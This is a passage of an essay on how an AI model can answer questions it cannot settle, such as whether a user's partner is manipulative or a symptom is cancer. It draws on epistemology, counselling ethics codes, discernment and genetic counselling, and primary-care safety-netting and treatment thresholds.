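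By that standard, an assistant in Case 1 can recommend raising the problem on a calm day or telling a trusted friend what has been happening. Both steps make sense whether or not the partner is manipulative, and neither is hard to undo. Recommending that the user leave doesn't meet the standard yet, because leaving is a large step to take on a 27 per cent chance, and the user might have good reasons to stay or go that they haven't mentioned.

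In *Norms of Assertion*, Kvanvig notes that all sides in the debate agree a rule of assertion can give way when someone's life is at stake. If a user writes that their partner is breaking down the door, the assistant should tell them to get out and call for help without first considering what it knows about the partner's motives.

An assistant that offers no recommendation may also drive the user away. *Adaptive Capitulation* (2026), which concerns replies to vulnerable people, warns that overly restrictive answers lead users to give up or find a way around the restrictions, while simply doing what users ask abandons a duty of care. It argues that developers have mostly treated this as a choice between safety and autonomy, and have said too little about the replies in between.

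### Autonomy

*In Defence of Causing Patients to Worry* (Cox and Fritz, 2025) cites a widely used definition of autonomy from medical ethics, in which people govern themselves by acting on their own plan intentionally, with understanding and without interference. This definition supports two arguments about Case 1 that seem to conflict.

When a user asks whether to end a relationship, respect for their autonomy is a reason to leave the decision to them. They will live with the result, and only they can say how much unhappiness the relationship is worth. An assistant that confidently says "leave him" might replace the user's plan with somebody else's.

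Respect for autonomy is also a reason for the assistant to tell users what it thinks. People need information to understand what they're choosing, and an adult who asks for an opinion is already exercising their autonomy. People often ask friends about their partners and then ignore what they hear. An assistant that withholds its opinion because "it's your decision" treats the user as someone who couldn't hear an opinion and then ignore it.

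The two arguments are compatible, because one is about who decides and the other is about what that person is told. An assistant goes wrong when it answers a question about evidence with a remark about who should decide. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which classifies assistants' replies, puts "I can't know for certain", "This is ultimately your decision to make" and "I'm not comfortable being the one to decide this for you" in three different classes. Only the first tells the user anything about the evidence. If uncertainty is the real reason for withholding a verdict, the assistant should say so.

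*Beyond Epistemia* (2026) argues that, besides a formal right to accept or reject what a model produces, people need help comparing its claims with the evidence, asking for other interpretations, and giving their own reasons for accepting a claim, rejecting it or suspending judgement. In Case 1, that means showing the user which details fit manipulation, which fit bad arguing, and which fit both.

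Some users would rather not decide. Cox and Fritz cite evidence that clinicians underestimate how much patients want information and overestimate how much they want to make the decisions. A person can freely choose to hand a decision to someone else, and a patient is often wise to let a doctor choose a drug. In Case 1, though, the assistant has heard only one side of a few quarrels, and it should tell the user so before they rely on its verdict.

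### Is declining to conclude paternalistic?

A user who hears "I can't tell" might answer, "You do have an opinion. You just think I can't handle it." This is a charge of paternalism, which means interfering with people for their own good. Philosophers call one form of it epistemic paternalism. On the usual definition, which Bullock sets out in *Knowing and Not-knowing for your own good*, this means interfering with people's freedom to inquire as they see fit, without consulting them, and at least partly to improve what they know or understand.

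An assistant that has no verdict can't fairly be accused of withholding one. The accusation is fair if the assistant has concluded that the user's partner is manipulative but says "I can't tell" so that the user will work it out alone, and in that case the assistant is also lying.

In *Epistemic Paternalism*, Ahlstrom-Vij (2013) argues that it is sometimes right to withhold information from people so that they reason better. People overrate their own reasoning, so they see why others need help to think clearly but not why they do, and someone else may have to impose that help. A standard example is a judge who keeps a defendant's past crimes from the jury so that the jurors weigh the evidence better. An assistant's developer could similarly argue that a user who hears an early "yes" will stop looking for other explanations. That fear is reasonable, since people tend to stick with their first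 verdict.

Bullock replies with a dilemma. If better knowledge matters because it improves people's lives, then epistemic paternalism is just ordinary paternalism, and it would sometimes justify leaving people worse informed. For example, a doctor could give a sugar pill and call it medicine, or a government could exaggerate the dangers of drugs. If knowledge matters for its own sake, it seems too weak a reason to override someone's right to be left alone. Bullock imagines playing physics lectures to a sleeping person who has no interest in physics. The sleeper would learn something but could still rightly complain.

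Ahlstrom-Vij would permit an interference only when no practical or moral reason counts against it. Bullock thinks a person's claim to decide whether others interfere with them is always such a reason, so someone has to weigh the reasons in each case. An assistant knows too little about the user to weigh them well, but it can ask, "I do lean one way. Would you like to hear it now, or after we've gone through what happened?" Once it consults the user, it is no longer being paternalistic, and a user who wants to think first can still do so.

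Volunteering a verdict can be paternalistic as well. In another of Bullock's examples, a pregnant woman no longer wants the result of a genetic test that would reassure her. Bullock thinks her doctor should probably tell her anyway, but accepts that doing so overrides her wishes. If a user asks only for help wording an apology to their partner, an assistant that says "Your partner is manipulative" also overrides the user's wishes, and does so on much weaker evidence than a test result.

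### Uncertainty that worries people

Another reason for keeping quiet is to spare someone worry. Fifty years ago, doctors commonly didn't tell patients that they had terminal cancer. Few would defend that now, but doctors still often keep quiet about a possible serious diagnosis that hasn't been confirmed, according to Cox and Fritz, who think this is usually a mistake.

They first ask whether worry is a harm. They count something as harming a person only if the person would have been better off overall without it. Worry that sends a patient back to the doctor when a symptom persists may do them good. Worry does harm when it is out of proportion to the risk, or when the patient can do nothing about its cause. Even then, a doctor may be right to tell the patient, because openness can bring enough understanding and trust to outweigh the distress.

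The evidence reviewed is limited but mostly favours telling patients about uncertainty. In a study that used videos of consultations, patients found frank talk about uncertainty only marginally more worrying, and most preferred it. When doctors in acute care didn't explain why they were ordering tests, some patients imagined frightening and inaccurate reasons. A study of missed cancers found that patients had often taken an early, harmless diagnosis as final. But no research has yet established that hearing about uncertainty makes patients return when they should. A minority react badly to it, and age, education and similar facts don't reliably predict who will.

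In Case 2, then, the assistant shouldn't hide the possibility of cancer to keep the user calm. Telling them when to see a doctor gives them something to do about the worry.

The medical argument applies less well to Case 1. Telling a user "This could be someone trying to control you" may alert them to a real danger, but a mistaken suspicion can hurt an innocent partner and damage the relationship. A doctor who mentions cancer to a healthy patient worries only that patient. The assistant should still mention the possibility, along with the innocent explanation and something the user can check.

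### "Just say yes or no"

Suppose the user in Case 1 has heard all this and writes, "Just say yes or no." The user has given no new evidence but may now be asking for something different. "Is my partner manipulative?" calls for a flat answer, whereas "Do you think so?" invites a weaker one. Mandelkern and Dorst describe a game-show contestant who says they don't know when the Seven Years' War began. When the host tells them to guess, they answer, "The war started in 1760." The answer is wrong but acceptable, because everyone watching knows it's a guess.

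People who demand a yes or no often suspect that the other party has a view and is withholding it, so the user may hear a bare "yes" as a confession. The assistant has at least four ways to reply.

It could decline again:

> "I still can't tell whether your partner is manipulative."

This is honest, since pressure from the user doesn't improve the evidence. But it doesn't answer a user who is now asking for a guess, or reassure one who suspects the assistant of hiding something.

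It could give a labelled best guess:

> "My guess is no. Most of what you describe also happens between people who just argue badly. But I've only heard one side, and I'd change my mind if you told me you were afraid to disagree."

A hedged guess respects the user's request and tells them how little evidence supports the guess. Van Elswyk argues in *Hedged testimony* that a hedge changes what a listener may reasonably believe on the speaker's word and reduces the speaker's responsibility. But the listener has to notice and remember the hedge. A week later, the user may recall only that the assistant said no, and if their partner is dangerous, that memory could help keep them in the relationship. Reduced responsibility also tempts the assistant to guess, because it has less to answer for if the guess is wrong, while the user bears the consequences.

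A conditional verdict avoids some of this:

> "If your partner threatens you, or punishes you for seeing friends, then yes. If the two of you can talk it over afterwards and your partner takes your side seriously, then probably not."

The assistant can have good grounds for each "if" sentence without knowing which one applies. The user can find out which does and apply it to their own life. But the assistant chooses the conditions, and a badly chosen condition misleads as surely as a bad verdict. Users may also read their hopes into the answer. For example, someone who wants to stay can decide that a threat was only a joke.

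Finally, it could flip a coin and report the result:

> "Yes."

Giving the coin's verdict without mentioning the coin is the worst of the four, and it is no better when the coin happens to be right. Maitra and Weatherson illustrate this with a second Raj, who buys flood insurance because a Magic 8-Ball, a fortune-telling toy, told him to. Buying it is still the best choice, but he can't properly tell anyone that it is, because he has no decent basis for the claim. If the assistant does mention the coin, it is honest but useless. A coin is good for choosing between two restaurants when the user likes both equally and is tired of deciding, but it carries no information about what the partner intends.

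The conditional verdict is usually the best reply. The assistant can then offer a guess, labelled as one, if the user still wants it. The conditional verdict also works for "Should I leave?", where a guess would depend on the user's own values. The assistant might say, "If you'd want to leave even if your partner meant no harm, you don't need to know whether they're manipulative."

### One adviser, millions of users

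An assistant that gives a rash opinion about someone's partner may give the same opinion to everyone who describes the same kind of quarrel, while a friend who does so affects one couple. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (2026), a study of AI-assisted programming, raises the general question of what happens when many people adopt the same recommendation, even if it is acceptable in each case.

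The number of people an assistant answers doesn't by itself show that it needs better evidence than a friend does. On the made-up figures, if a million people gave the account in Case 1 and the assistant told them all "yes", it would be wrong about roughly 727,000 partners. A million separate friends who were wrong equally often would make as many mistakes.

The assistant changes the pattern of the mistakes. Friends have different biases, so a user who asks three of them will often hear disagreement and think again. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) explains that independent errors tend to cancel out when people pool their judgements, whereas shared errors accumulate. If different companies' assistants also share a bias, asking a second assistant does little to check the first.

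In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue that people exaggerate such dangers. They write mainly about employers who all use one hiring algorithm. They point out that human judges share biases too, and that a fault may be easier to find and correct in one system than in many. In their simulations, a single system that averaged many independent estimates chose better candidates than separate systems did, but a single system with only one estimate did worse than either.

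They take more seriously the danger that everyone stops trying alternatives. They simulated people choosing repeatedly between two options, each person picking whichever had the better record so far. When everyone shared one record, an early run of bad luck could put them all off the better option, and they were more likely to miss it than separate groups that each kept their own record. Something similar could happen with advice. If assistants told every user with a silent, resentful partner to leave, nobody would learn how many of those couples would have recovered.

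An assistant that always declines also gives every user the same reply. If the same million users all heard only "I can't tell", about 273,000 people with manipulative partners would get no warning. The number of users is therefore a reason to prefer replies that depend on the user's circumstances over any stock reply. A conditional verdict works well because two users can apply the same words to their own circumstances and reach different answers.

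The argument also assumes that people do what assistants tell them, and the evidence on that is mixed. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment by Luettgau and colleagues in which people reported following an AI's advice on health, careers and relationships after talking to it for 20 minutes. It also cites a finding that people seldom adopted moral advice when the AI justified it badly. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants decided about a donation after talking to a chatbot, talking to another person, or getting no advice. They rated the chatbots as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, but their donations did not differ. Giving to charity is very different from leaving a partner, so we can't infer much from either result about how many users would act on a verdict in Case 1.

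### When declining is dishonest

"I can't tell" is a claim about the evidence, and it can be false. Suppose the user in Case 1 pastes in a long exchange of messages in which the partner writes, "I knew you remembered it right. I said you didn't because you always give in when you doubt yourself." If the user asks again whether the partner is manipulative, the assistant should say, "Going by these messages, yes. Your partner says they made you doubt your memory to get their way." The phrase "going by these messages" allows for the possibility that they are fake. Answering "I've only heard one side" would now be dishonest, because the messages include the partner's side. Anthropic's guidance for its models calls this kind of deliberate vagueness "epistemic cowardice".

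The same can happen in Case 3. If several large, careful trials all find that a supplement does nothing, it is untrue that "the science is unsettled", even if the results will disappoint the user.

An assistant can also be dishonest, though more mildly, by claiming to have no view when the evidence favors one answer without settling it. Mandelkern and Dorst point out that it sounds incoherent to say "Claire will probably win, but it's not as if I think she'll win." An assistant that finds one answer more likely should say which one.

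Answering "yes" to the user's question about their partner doesn't settle whether the user should leave. The assistant should recommend leaving if the messages show that the user is in danger. Otherwise, it can say what it would consider and let the user decide.

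## What do counsellors do when a client asks for a verdict?

Counsellors also hear questions like those in Case 1, and their professional bodies have written rules about them. Under these rules, the client decides whether to leave a partner, however much the counsellor knows. A counsellor who has never met the partner usually lacks the evidence needed to describe the partner's psychology.

### Who decides

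The most direct rule is in the American Association for Marriage and Family Therapy's 2015 code, under which therapists must make clear to clients that decisions about separation, divorce and reconciliation are the clients' own responsibility, and help them understand the consequences. Under the American Counseling Association's 2014 code, counsellors must avoid imposing their own values on clients, and the 2026 draft of the *ACA Code of Ethics* keeps that rule. The association planned to adopt the final version in autumn 2026, according to NBCC's *Understanding the Upcoming Changes to the ACA Code of Ethics* (2026).

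These rules stop counsellors from imposing their values on a client, but not from mentioning them. A therapist who explains the consequences of a divorce may also have to tell the client things they don't want to hear.

### "Is my ex a narcissist?"

Answering this question means giving an opinion about someone who isn't present. Standard 9.01 of the American Psychological Association's ethics code requires psychologists in the United States to have enough information to support any opinion they give, and to describe someone's psychological characteristics only after an adequate examination. If an examination still isn't practical after reasonable efforts, they must explain how the lack of one affects the reliability of their opinion and limit their conclusions accordingly. When it is appropriate to work from records alone, they must say that they did so and name their sources. The association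 is revising the code, and a task force was due to discuss the current draft at the association's August 2026 convention, according to its *Ethics Committee Presents*.

Psychiatrists have a stricter rule for public figures. In 1964, 1,189 psychiatrists told the magazine *Fact* that Barry Goldwater, then running for president, was psychologically unfit for the office. They could take part without having examined him. *As Another Election Looms, the Goldwater Rule Remains Relevant as Ever*, in Psychiatric News, recounts how the episode led the American Psychiatric Association to adopt the Goldwater Rule in 1973. Under the rule, psychiatrists may explain psychiatric issues in general, but may not offer a professional opinion about a public figure without an examination and proper authorization.

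Under the American Psychiatric Association's *APA Ethics Committee Opinion*, issued in March 2017, psychiatrists give a professional opinion whenever they draw on their psychiatric training to comment on how someone behaves or speaks, even if they don't offer a diagnosis. Saying that a person does *not* have an illness also counts. The committee gives three reasons for the rule: the person hasn't consented; a diagnosis requires a thorough history, an examination and sometimes information from other people; and patients who see psychiatrists diagnosing strangers may lose confidence in their own diagnoses or feel stigmatised by them.

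Some psychiatrists object that they have a civic duty to speak when a leader seems dangerous. *The Ethics of APA's Goldwater Rule* (2016) also lists the right to speak one's conscience among the problems the rule raises. The committee replies that a psychiatrist may criticise a politician as a citizen, but not in a professional role. That separation is hard to maintain, since an audience that knows the speaker is a psychiatrist will probably take any remark about a politician's mind as expert opinion. Other critics point out that psychiatrists sometimes give courts an opinion on someone they haven't examined. The committee answers that the court has authorised that work and the psychiatrist must state its limits.

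An ex-partner is rarely a public figure, so a closer precedent is a custody case in the American Psychiatric Association's *Opinions of the Ethics Committee on The Principles of Medical Ethics* (2025). Someone sent a court a report on a mother's mental state after reading her child's hospital records and interviewing her ex-husband. The committee said this was inappropriate because standard practice is to examine everyone involved. If reasonable efforts to examine everyone fail, a psychiatrist may still give an opinion that clearly identifies the limits of the sources, but should give none if the sources are inadequate.

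By that standard, an assistant that has heard only from the user should not say whether the ex is a narcissist. Even a complete and truthful account would not be enough for a diagnosis. Narcissistic personality disorder is a lasting pattern that shows up across many parts of a person's life, and the user mostly saw how the ex behaved in one relationship, perhaps during its worst months.

The committee's other reasons apply less well to an assistant. It has no profession's reputation to protect, and a private conversation stigmatises the ex less than a magazine survey would. But users may take a diagnosis as expert opinion because the assistant can recite the diagnostic criteria, and they may repeat the diagnosis to friends or to a judge.

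In ordinary speech, "narcissist" often just means someone selfish. The assistant can ask which sense the user has in mind, and it can judge behaviour without diagnosing anyone:

> "I can't confirm or rule out that your ex has a personality disorder. A clinician would have to examine them. But if they read your messages and mocked you in front of your friends, they violated your privacy and were cruel to you. Are you trying to make sense of what happened, or deciding whether to see them again?"

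The question at the end matters because the user may not need the diagnosis. For example, someone can decide whether to answer an ex's message based on how the ex treated them.

### Staying neutral on purpose

Motivational interviewing is a style of counselling that William Miller and Stephen Rollnick developed, at first for people with alcohol problems. The counsellor draws out the client's own reasons for changing instead of arguing for change directly. Usually the counsellor favours a direction, such as drinking less. When it is unclear which direction would be better for the client, UNC School of Medicine's *Conversations About Change* (2025) advises clinicians to stay balanced. Miller and Rollnick call this counselling with neutrality, or equipoise.

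Trainees have to learn which cases call for neutrality. UNC School of Medicine's *Counseling with Neutrality* (2025) lists some of Miller and Rollnick's examples, including an adult considering donating a kidney to a relative, a woman considering an abortion, and a woman whom a court has sent for treatment after her third drunk-driving conviction. Most counsellors would stay neutral about the kidney donation, but few would about the drunk driving. They disagree more about another example, a homeless man who is comfortable living on the street.

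Neutrality takes effort because counsellors can influence clients without meaning to. AIPC's *Counselling with Equipoise*, a training article, describes a woman who may leave her husband. She says that they have grown apart and she feels she has wasted years, but that he is a good father and she cares what happens to him. A counsellor could accurately reply that she has missed out on romance but the couple have brought up their children well, or could mention the children first and end on the missing intimacy. People tend to respond to the last thing they hear, so the first summary would probably lead her to talk about reasons to stay and the second about reasons to go. The article offers this as practical experience and cites no experiment, but an assistant that always ends its summaries with the case for leaving could plausibly have the same effect.

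To stay neutral, counsellors usually use the decisional balance. Benjamin Franklin described an early version in a 1772 letter to Joseph Priestley, who had asked for help with a hard decision. Franklin divided a sheet of paper into two columns, for and against, and added reasons over three or four days. He then crossed out reasons that balanced each other, sometimes two on one side and three on the other, until he could see which side had more left. He thought such decisions were hard because people rarely have all the reasons in mind at once.

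In Case 1, a counsellor might use it like this:

1. Check that neutrality is appropriate, which includes asking about danger.
2. Offer the exercise and ask whether the client wants to try it.
3. Draw four boxes, for the good and bad sides of staying and the good and bad sides of leaving.
4. Ask the client to fill in each box, and give all four the same time and interest.
5. Read the reasons back without favouring a side, and let the client decide how much each one matters.

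An assistant can do all of this in a chat. It can also explain a method for deciding without giving an opinion on the decision, as Franklin did for Priestley.

A decisional balance can still affect what people do. Miller and Gary Rose reviewed the evidence in 2015 and, according to AIPC's summary, advised counsellors to use it to stay neutral, but not to help an undecided client towards a particular change. In a trial with 509 heavy-drinking students, Carey and colleagues found that motivational interviewing alone reduced drinking. When they added a decisional balance, the students did no better than those in the control group. The researchers suspected that the exercise had reminded students what they liked about drinking. An earlier trial of the exercise on its own, with 131 students, found no effect on drinking after two weeks or six months.

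The effect of weighing pros and cons seems to depend on whether a person has already decided. In four experiments, Nenkov and Gollwitzer asked people to consider the good and bad consequences of pursuing a personal goal. Those who were still undecided became less committed to the goal, while those who had already decided became more committed, apparently because they defended their choice. Similarly, gym members who went through the pros and cons of attending kept up their attendance better than members who didn't.

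Most of this research is about drinking, exercise and similar goals, so it may not carry over to separation. If it does, a user who is wavering about leaving may waver more after writing a balanced list, and a user who has privately decided may become surer. The counsellor can accept these effects if there is no good reason to prefer either outcome. But if the partner is violent, a list that reminds the user of the good times could do real harm.

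Counsellors sometimes stay neutral even when they have an opinion. An assistant that does this should tell the user that it leans one way, because hiding that would be close to evasion.

### Couples who disagree about divorce

The decisional balance suits one person with mixed feelings, but often one partner is leaning towards divorce while the other wants to save the marriage. The therapist Bill Doherty estimates that this is true of at least 30 per cent of couples who come to therapy, according to Psychotherapy Networker's *When One Partner Wants Out*. Ordinary couples therapy works badly for them because it is designed for partners who both want to work on the relationship. Doherty's alternative, discernment counselling, lasts about five sessions and aims to give the partners clarity and confidence about what to do next, rather than to repair the marriage.

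The Family Institute's *Discernment Counseling* describes three paths that the counsellor sets out at the start. The couple can leave things as they are for now, pursue a good divorce, or commit to six months of couples therapy, during which neither partner pursues divorce. Couples who choose therapy aren't promising to stay married for life, and can make a more lasting decision when the six months are over. In much of each discernment counselling session, the counsellor talks with each partner separately, asking how the marriage reached this point and what that partner contributed to its problems.

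Doherty, Harris and Wilde (2016), in *Discernment Counseling for "Mixed-Agenda" Couples*, analysed 100 consecutive cases. About half of the couples chose therapy to try to reconcile, and most of the rest chose divorce. Because the cases were consecutive, the researchers couldn't pick out their successes. But there was no comparison group, so nobody knows what these couples would have chosen without the counselling. The split doesn't show whether they chose well, but it suggests that the counsellors weren't steering every couple the same way.

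The method replaces a question nobody can answer yet, whether the marriage will work, with a smaller one about the next six months. An assistant can do the same for the user in Case 1, for example by suggesting that the couple try counselling and agree on a date to review how things are going. Asking users about their own part in the quarrels takes more care. The question can correct a one-sided story, but someone whose partner blames them for everything may hear it as another accusation.

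### "What would you do?"

Genetic counsellors help people understand inherited risks and test results, including results from tests during pregnancy. The profession long treated nondirectiveness, or not steering clients towards a choice, as a central principle. The principle was partly a reaction against eugenics, whose supporters had told people whether they should have children. It also drew on the psychologist Carl Rogers, who believed that clients tend to find a healthy direction for themselves if a therapist provides the right conditions.

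When clients ask "What would you do?", a counsellor may ask why they want to know, since the question can mean "Am I a bad person if I end this pregnancy?" The counsellor may instead describe how people in the same position have reached different decisions, and why. Some counsellors answer the question but explain which of their own circumstances and values shaped the answer. An AI assistant can't honestly do the same, because it has never been pregnant or married. It can say what it would weigh most heavily, and how a person with other priorities might choose differently.

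Counsellors value neutrality more consistently than they practise it. Bartels and colleagues surveyed 383 genetic counsellors in the 1990s and found that about 96 per cent considered nondirectiveness very important, yet 72 per cent said they were sometimes directive. Michie and colleagues (1997) rated transcripts of 131 consultations and found that each contained, on average, nearly six pieces of advice and about as many statements evaluating something the client had said or might do. Some advice, such as "Bring your partner next time", doesn't undermine a client's choice, but the sessions were still less neutral than the profession's ideal.

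Not all clients want neutrality. Michie's team found that about half of the patients came expecting advice, and that those who expected it and got it were less concerned afterwards. This is a reason to answer people's questions, but it doesn't show that the advice was good.

Seymour Kessler, a psychologist and genetic counsellor, argued that the profession had confused nondirectiveness with saying as little as possible. He thought it meant actively helping clients to direct themselves, a skill in which many counsellors had too little training. Jon Weil went further and proposed in 2003 that the profession stop treating nondirectiveness as its guiding principle. Their shared complaint is persuasive, because a counsellor who answers every hard question with "It's up to you" protects the client from pressure but leaves them alone with the decision. Defenders of the older ideal can fairly reply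 that a frightened client may find even mild advice hard to resist.

### Does giving advice help?

Therapists who go by their own preferences tend to underestimate how much direction clients want. Cooper and colleagues (2019) found that laypeople wanted more direction from a therapist than mental health professionals wanted for themselves. Meeting clients' preferences seems to help. In a meta-analysis of 53 studies, Swift and colleagues (2018) found that clients who received the kind of therapy they preferred, or were given a choice, dropped out less often and did somewhat better. The preferences in those studies ranged from the type of treatment to the therapist's characteristics, so the result supports asking clients what they want more than it supports giving verdicts.

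Directing a client can also backfire. Beutler and colleagues (2011) combined 12 studies of clients who differed in how strongly they resisted being told what to do. More resistant clients did better with less directive therapists, while less resistant clients did better with more direction. A user who argues with every suggestion may therefore get more from questions, while one who asks plainly for advice may find questions useless.

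A counsellor can favour a direction without giving advice, and this sometimes works better than full neutrality. In a New Zealand trial of people dependent on alcohol, Sellman and colleagues compared motivational interviewing with counselling that didn't favour any direction. Six months later, the motivational interviewing group had less heavy drinking, while the neutral group did no better than people who had only the usual treatment.

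All of this evidence is limited for Case 1 because there is no agreed measure of whether leaving a partner was the right choice. Researchers can count drinks or score symptoms of depression because almost everyone agrees that fewer is better. A study could ask people a year later whether they regret their decision, but people tend to justify what they have already done, and those who stayed can't know how leaving would have gone. So the studies support direct advice about steps that make sense whether the client stays or leaves, such as sleeping before replying to an angry message, but they don't show that counsellors can tell which clients should leave.

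### When neutrality ends

Counsellors stop being neutral when someone is in danger, because the reasons for neutrality no longer hold. A counsellor stays neutral about a divorce because either choice could be good for the client and only the client can weigh them. But no reasonable person would find it acceptable for a partner to choke someone. Neutrality also respects the client's right to choose, but a client whose partner controls their money and threatens to take the children isn't choosing freely, and a child who is being hurt has had no say in the decision.

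Doherty advises against discernment counselling where there is a danger of domestic violence or where one partner is forcing the other to take part. Talking to each partner separately helps the counsellor identify these cases, since a frightened person may not describe the violence while their partner is listening.

Danger can also override confidentiality. The American Psychiatric Association considered a case in which a teenager told a psychiatrist about using drugs and asked the psychiatrist not to tell the parents. Its committee said that a mature enough patient is entitled to that secrecy unless the drug use puts the patient or someone else at risk of harm. It added that psychiatrists should explain this limit as soon as a patient asks them to keep a secret. In the United States, therapists must also report suspected child abuse. Reasonable suspicion is enough, without proof, because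 the report only starts an investigation.

For the same reason, an assistant can respond to danger without giving a verdict on the partner. If the user says, "He put his hands round my neck last night," the assistant should say that strangulation is a serious warning sign, urge the user to get medical care even if they feel fine, and tell them how to reach emergency services and a domestic violence helpline. If the account turns out to be wrong, those steps will have done little harm.

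But a counsellor who gives up neutrality about abuse may still be wrong to say "Leave tonight." Campbell and colleagues (2003) compared 220 women whose partners had killed them with 343 abused women who were still alive. Women who had separated from a highly controlling partner had roughly nine times the odds of being killed. The study can't show what would have happened to the same women had they stayed, and staying may be deadly too. But its findings show why domestic violence advocates help people plan when to leave, where to go and whom to tell. An assistant can say firmly "This is dangerous, and it isn't your fault" and still leave the timing to the user and an advocate. It should also ask whether the partner can read the conversation.

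The user in Case 1 hasn't said enough to show whether they are in danger, so a counsellor would ask directly: "Are you ever afraid of your partner? Do they stop you seeing people, or control your money?" An assistant should ask too, before listing pros and cons or suggesting couples therapy. A "yes" changes what the assistant should do next. Abuse is still possible if the user answers "no", because they may be ashamed or not yet recognise it.

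### Where the comparison with an assistant fails

A counsellor's neutrality depends on a relationship that an assistant usually lacks. A counsellor who says little in the first session expects to see the client again, and the American Counseling Association draft requires counsellors to keep reviewing their plans with clients. If the client arrives next week with a bruise, the counsellor can change their approach. An assistant's user may close the chat and never return, so the assistant has less reason to hold back something important for later. When it declines to give a verdict, it should tell the user in the same reply which signs of danger to watch for and where to get help.

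Counsellors also train under supervision, and other people can check their work. Someone reviewing a recording of the session with the woman unsure about her husband might ask the counsellor, "Why did you put those two things in that order?" The answer could reveal a bias before the next session. Companies can review samples of an assistant's conversations, but the user in Case 1 can't count on anyone noticing a slanted summary before they act on it.

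Counsellors don't always hear both partners either. GoodTherapy's *Discernment Counseling for Couples on the Brink of Divorce* warns that in individual therapy the therapist may hear only one side of the story, which can make it hard to find a way forward that serves the relationship. A therapist can at least propose a joint session, and can notice over several months whether the client describes every boss, friend and partner in the same way. This tells the therapist something about the client, though it doesn't supply the partner's account. An assistant with no memory of earlier conversations can't learn about a user over time in this way.

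An assistant may also be advising both partners without knowing it. The American Psychiatric Association committee considered a similar problem at a small college clinic, where psychiatrists sometimes discovered that a new patient's former partner was also their patient. The psychiatrists couldn't explain the conflict to the new patient without risking the other's privacy, and the committee accepted that they would have to decide case by case whether they could still be impartial. An assistant can't make that decision because it can't detect the conflict. If it tends to side with whoever is typing, it could tell each partner that the other is manipulative.

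## How do clinicians act without a diagnosis?

A counsellor can often leave a question open, because the client makes the decision and can take time over it. A doctor who doesn't know what is wrong with a patient still has to do something before the appointment ends, even if that is only to send the patient home. The methods doctors use for this would also help the user in Case 2, who has a new symptom and asks whether it is cancer.

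### From a symptom to a plan

Suppose the user is 45 and has had loose stools for two weeks, with no bleeding, fever or weight loss. A general practitioner (GP) would start with a working diagnosis, which is the explanation that seems most likely for now, though the doctor is ready to drop it. Here it might be a gut infection that is slow to clear. The doctor also keeps a list of alternatives, which for this user would include irritable bowel syndrome, coeliac disease, inflammatory bowel disease and bowel cancer. *Diagnostic uncertainty in primary care* (Cox, Miller and colleagues, 2021) reviews 16 studies of how doctors handle this stage. In one of them, Hewson and colleagues identified nine strategies for unclear cases, including treating the patient for the most likely condition while keeping another in mind.

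The doctor can also record a symptom instead of a disease, such as "change in bowel habit" rather than "gastroenteritis". A colleague who reads the name of a disease six months later may assume that someone established it. But when Darlow and colleagues interviewed 11 New Zealand GPs about low back pain, some admitted naming a cause they couldn't accurately diagnose, against the guidelines, to reassure their patients and themselves. They thought a simple label such as "muscle strain" encouraged patients to exercise, which helps. That is a reasonable defence, but it means that a patient whose pain has a rarer cause is given a diagnosis the doctor had no grounds for.

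Watchful waiting means holding off on tests and treatment to see how the symptom develops. An infection usually clears up within weeks and a tumour doesn't, so waiting helps to tell them apart. Russell, Boswell and colleagues (2024), in *How is diagnostic uncertainty communicated and managed in real world primary care*, call this the "test of time". They studied 90 recorded consultations with English patients aged 50 or over. The test works only if somebody decides when to stop waiting, but in just over half of the plans the GP gave no timescale.

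Safety-netting means telling the patient when to stop waiting and come back. The GP Roger Neighbour first described it as three questions for doctors to ask themselves, listed in *Development of a tool for coding safety-netting behaviours in primary care*: What do I expect to happen if I'm right? How will I know if I'm wrong? What would I do then? The doctor needs to turn the answers into practical advice about what to watch for, when to return, and what happens next.

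In Case 2, an assistant could fit all of this into one reply:

> "I can't tell from here whether this is cancer. Two weeks of loose stools at your age is more often an infection or an irritable bowel, but coeliac disease, inflammation and bowel cancer can start the same way. If you aren't back to normal a week from today, I recommend booking a GP appointment. They may test a stool sample for hidden blood. If you see blood or lose weight without trying, I recommend booking straight away instead of waiting the week. If you have severe pain or can't keep fluids down, you need emergency help."

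GPs' own advice is often vaguer than this. In *Safety netting in routine primary care consultations*, Edwards, Ridd and colleagues (2019) coded 318 recorded consultations and found safety-netting advice in 64.5 per cent of them. More than half of the advice was generic, such as "any problems, come back", and 78 per cent of it gave no timescale. Planned follow-ups gave many patients a second protection, and GPs either gave safety-netting advice or planned a follow-up for 84 per cent of the problems patients raised. An assistant that can't arrange a follow-up has only its advice to rely on, so that advice should be more specific than the average GP's.

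An assistant has the advantage of putting everything in writing. *Safety-netting communication during telephone consultations* (Edwards, Caddick and colleagues, 2026) found that GPs gave written advice in only four of 96 phone calls. Of 55 patients who had received safety-netting advice, 38 remembered it, while 13 of 35 who had received none thought they had. There is still little evidence that safety-netting prevents missed diagnoses. Researchers can't easily run a trial to test this, because withholding the advice from half of the patients might be unethical.

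### The treatment threshold

Sometimes a doctor should treat a disease before knowing that the patient has it. In 1975 Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer worked out how probable the disease has to be. Their model, which *The threshold model revisited* sets out, gives a value to each of four outcomes: *U*₁ if a sick patient gets the treatment, *U*₂ if a healthy patient gets it, *U*₃ if a sick patient goes without, and *U*₄ if a healthy patient goes without. If *p* is the probability of disease, the expected values are

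treating: *pU*₁ + (1 − *p*)*U*₂

not treating: *pU*₃ + (1 − *p*)*U*₄

The benefit of treating a sick patient, *B*, is *U*₁ − *U*₃. The harm of treating a healthy one, *H*, is *U*₄ − *U*₂. Subtracting the second line from the first gives *pB* − (1 − *p*)*H*, which is above zero exactly when

*p* > *H*/(*H* + *B*).

If *H* is 1 and *B* is 9, the threshold is 10 per cent. If a doctor treats 100 patients who each have a 20 per cent chance of the disease, about 20 of them gain 9 units each and 80 lose 1 unit each, for a net gain of 100. If each patient's chance were 5 per cent, treating all 100 would result in a net loss of 50.

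This is the formula for the answer threshold with *H*/*B* in place of *L*, but here it gives the threshold for treatment. When the probability of disease is 20 per cent, telling the patient "You have this disease" would be wrong four times in five, yet treating them for it is the better choice. A doctor can therefore be right to treat a patient for a disease without asserting that the patient has it.

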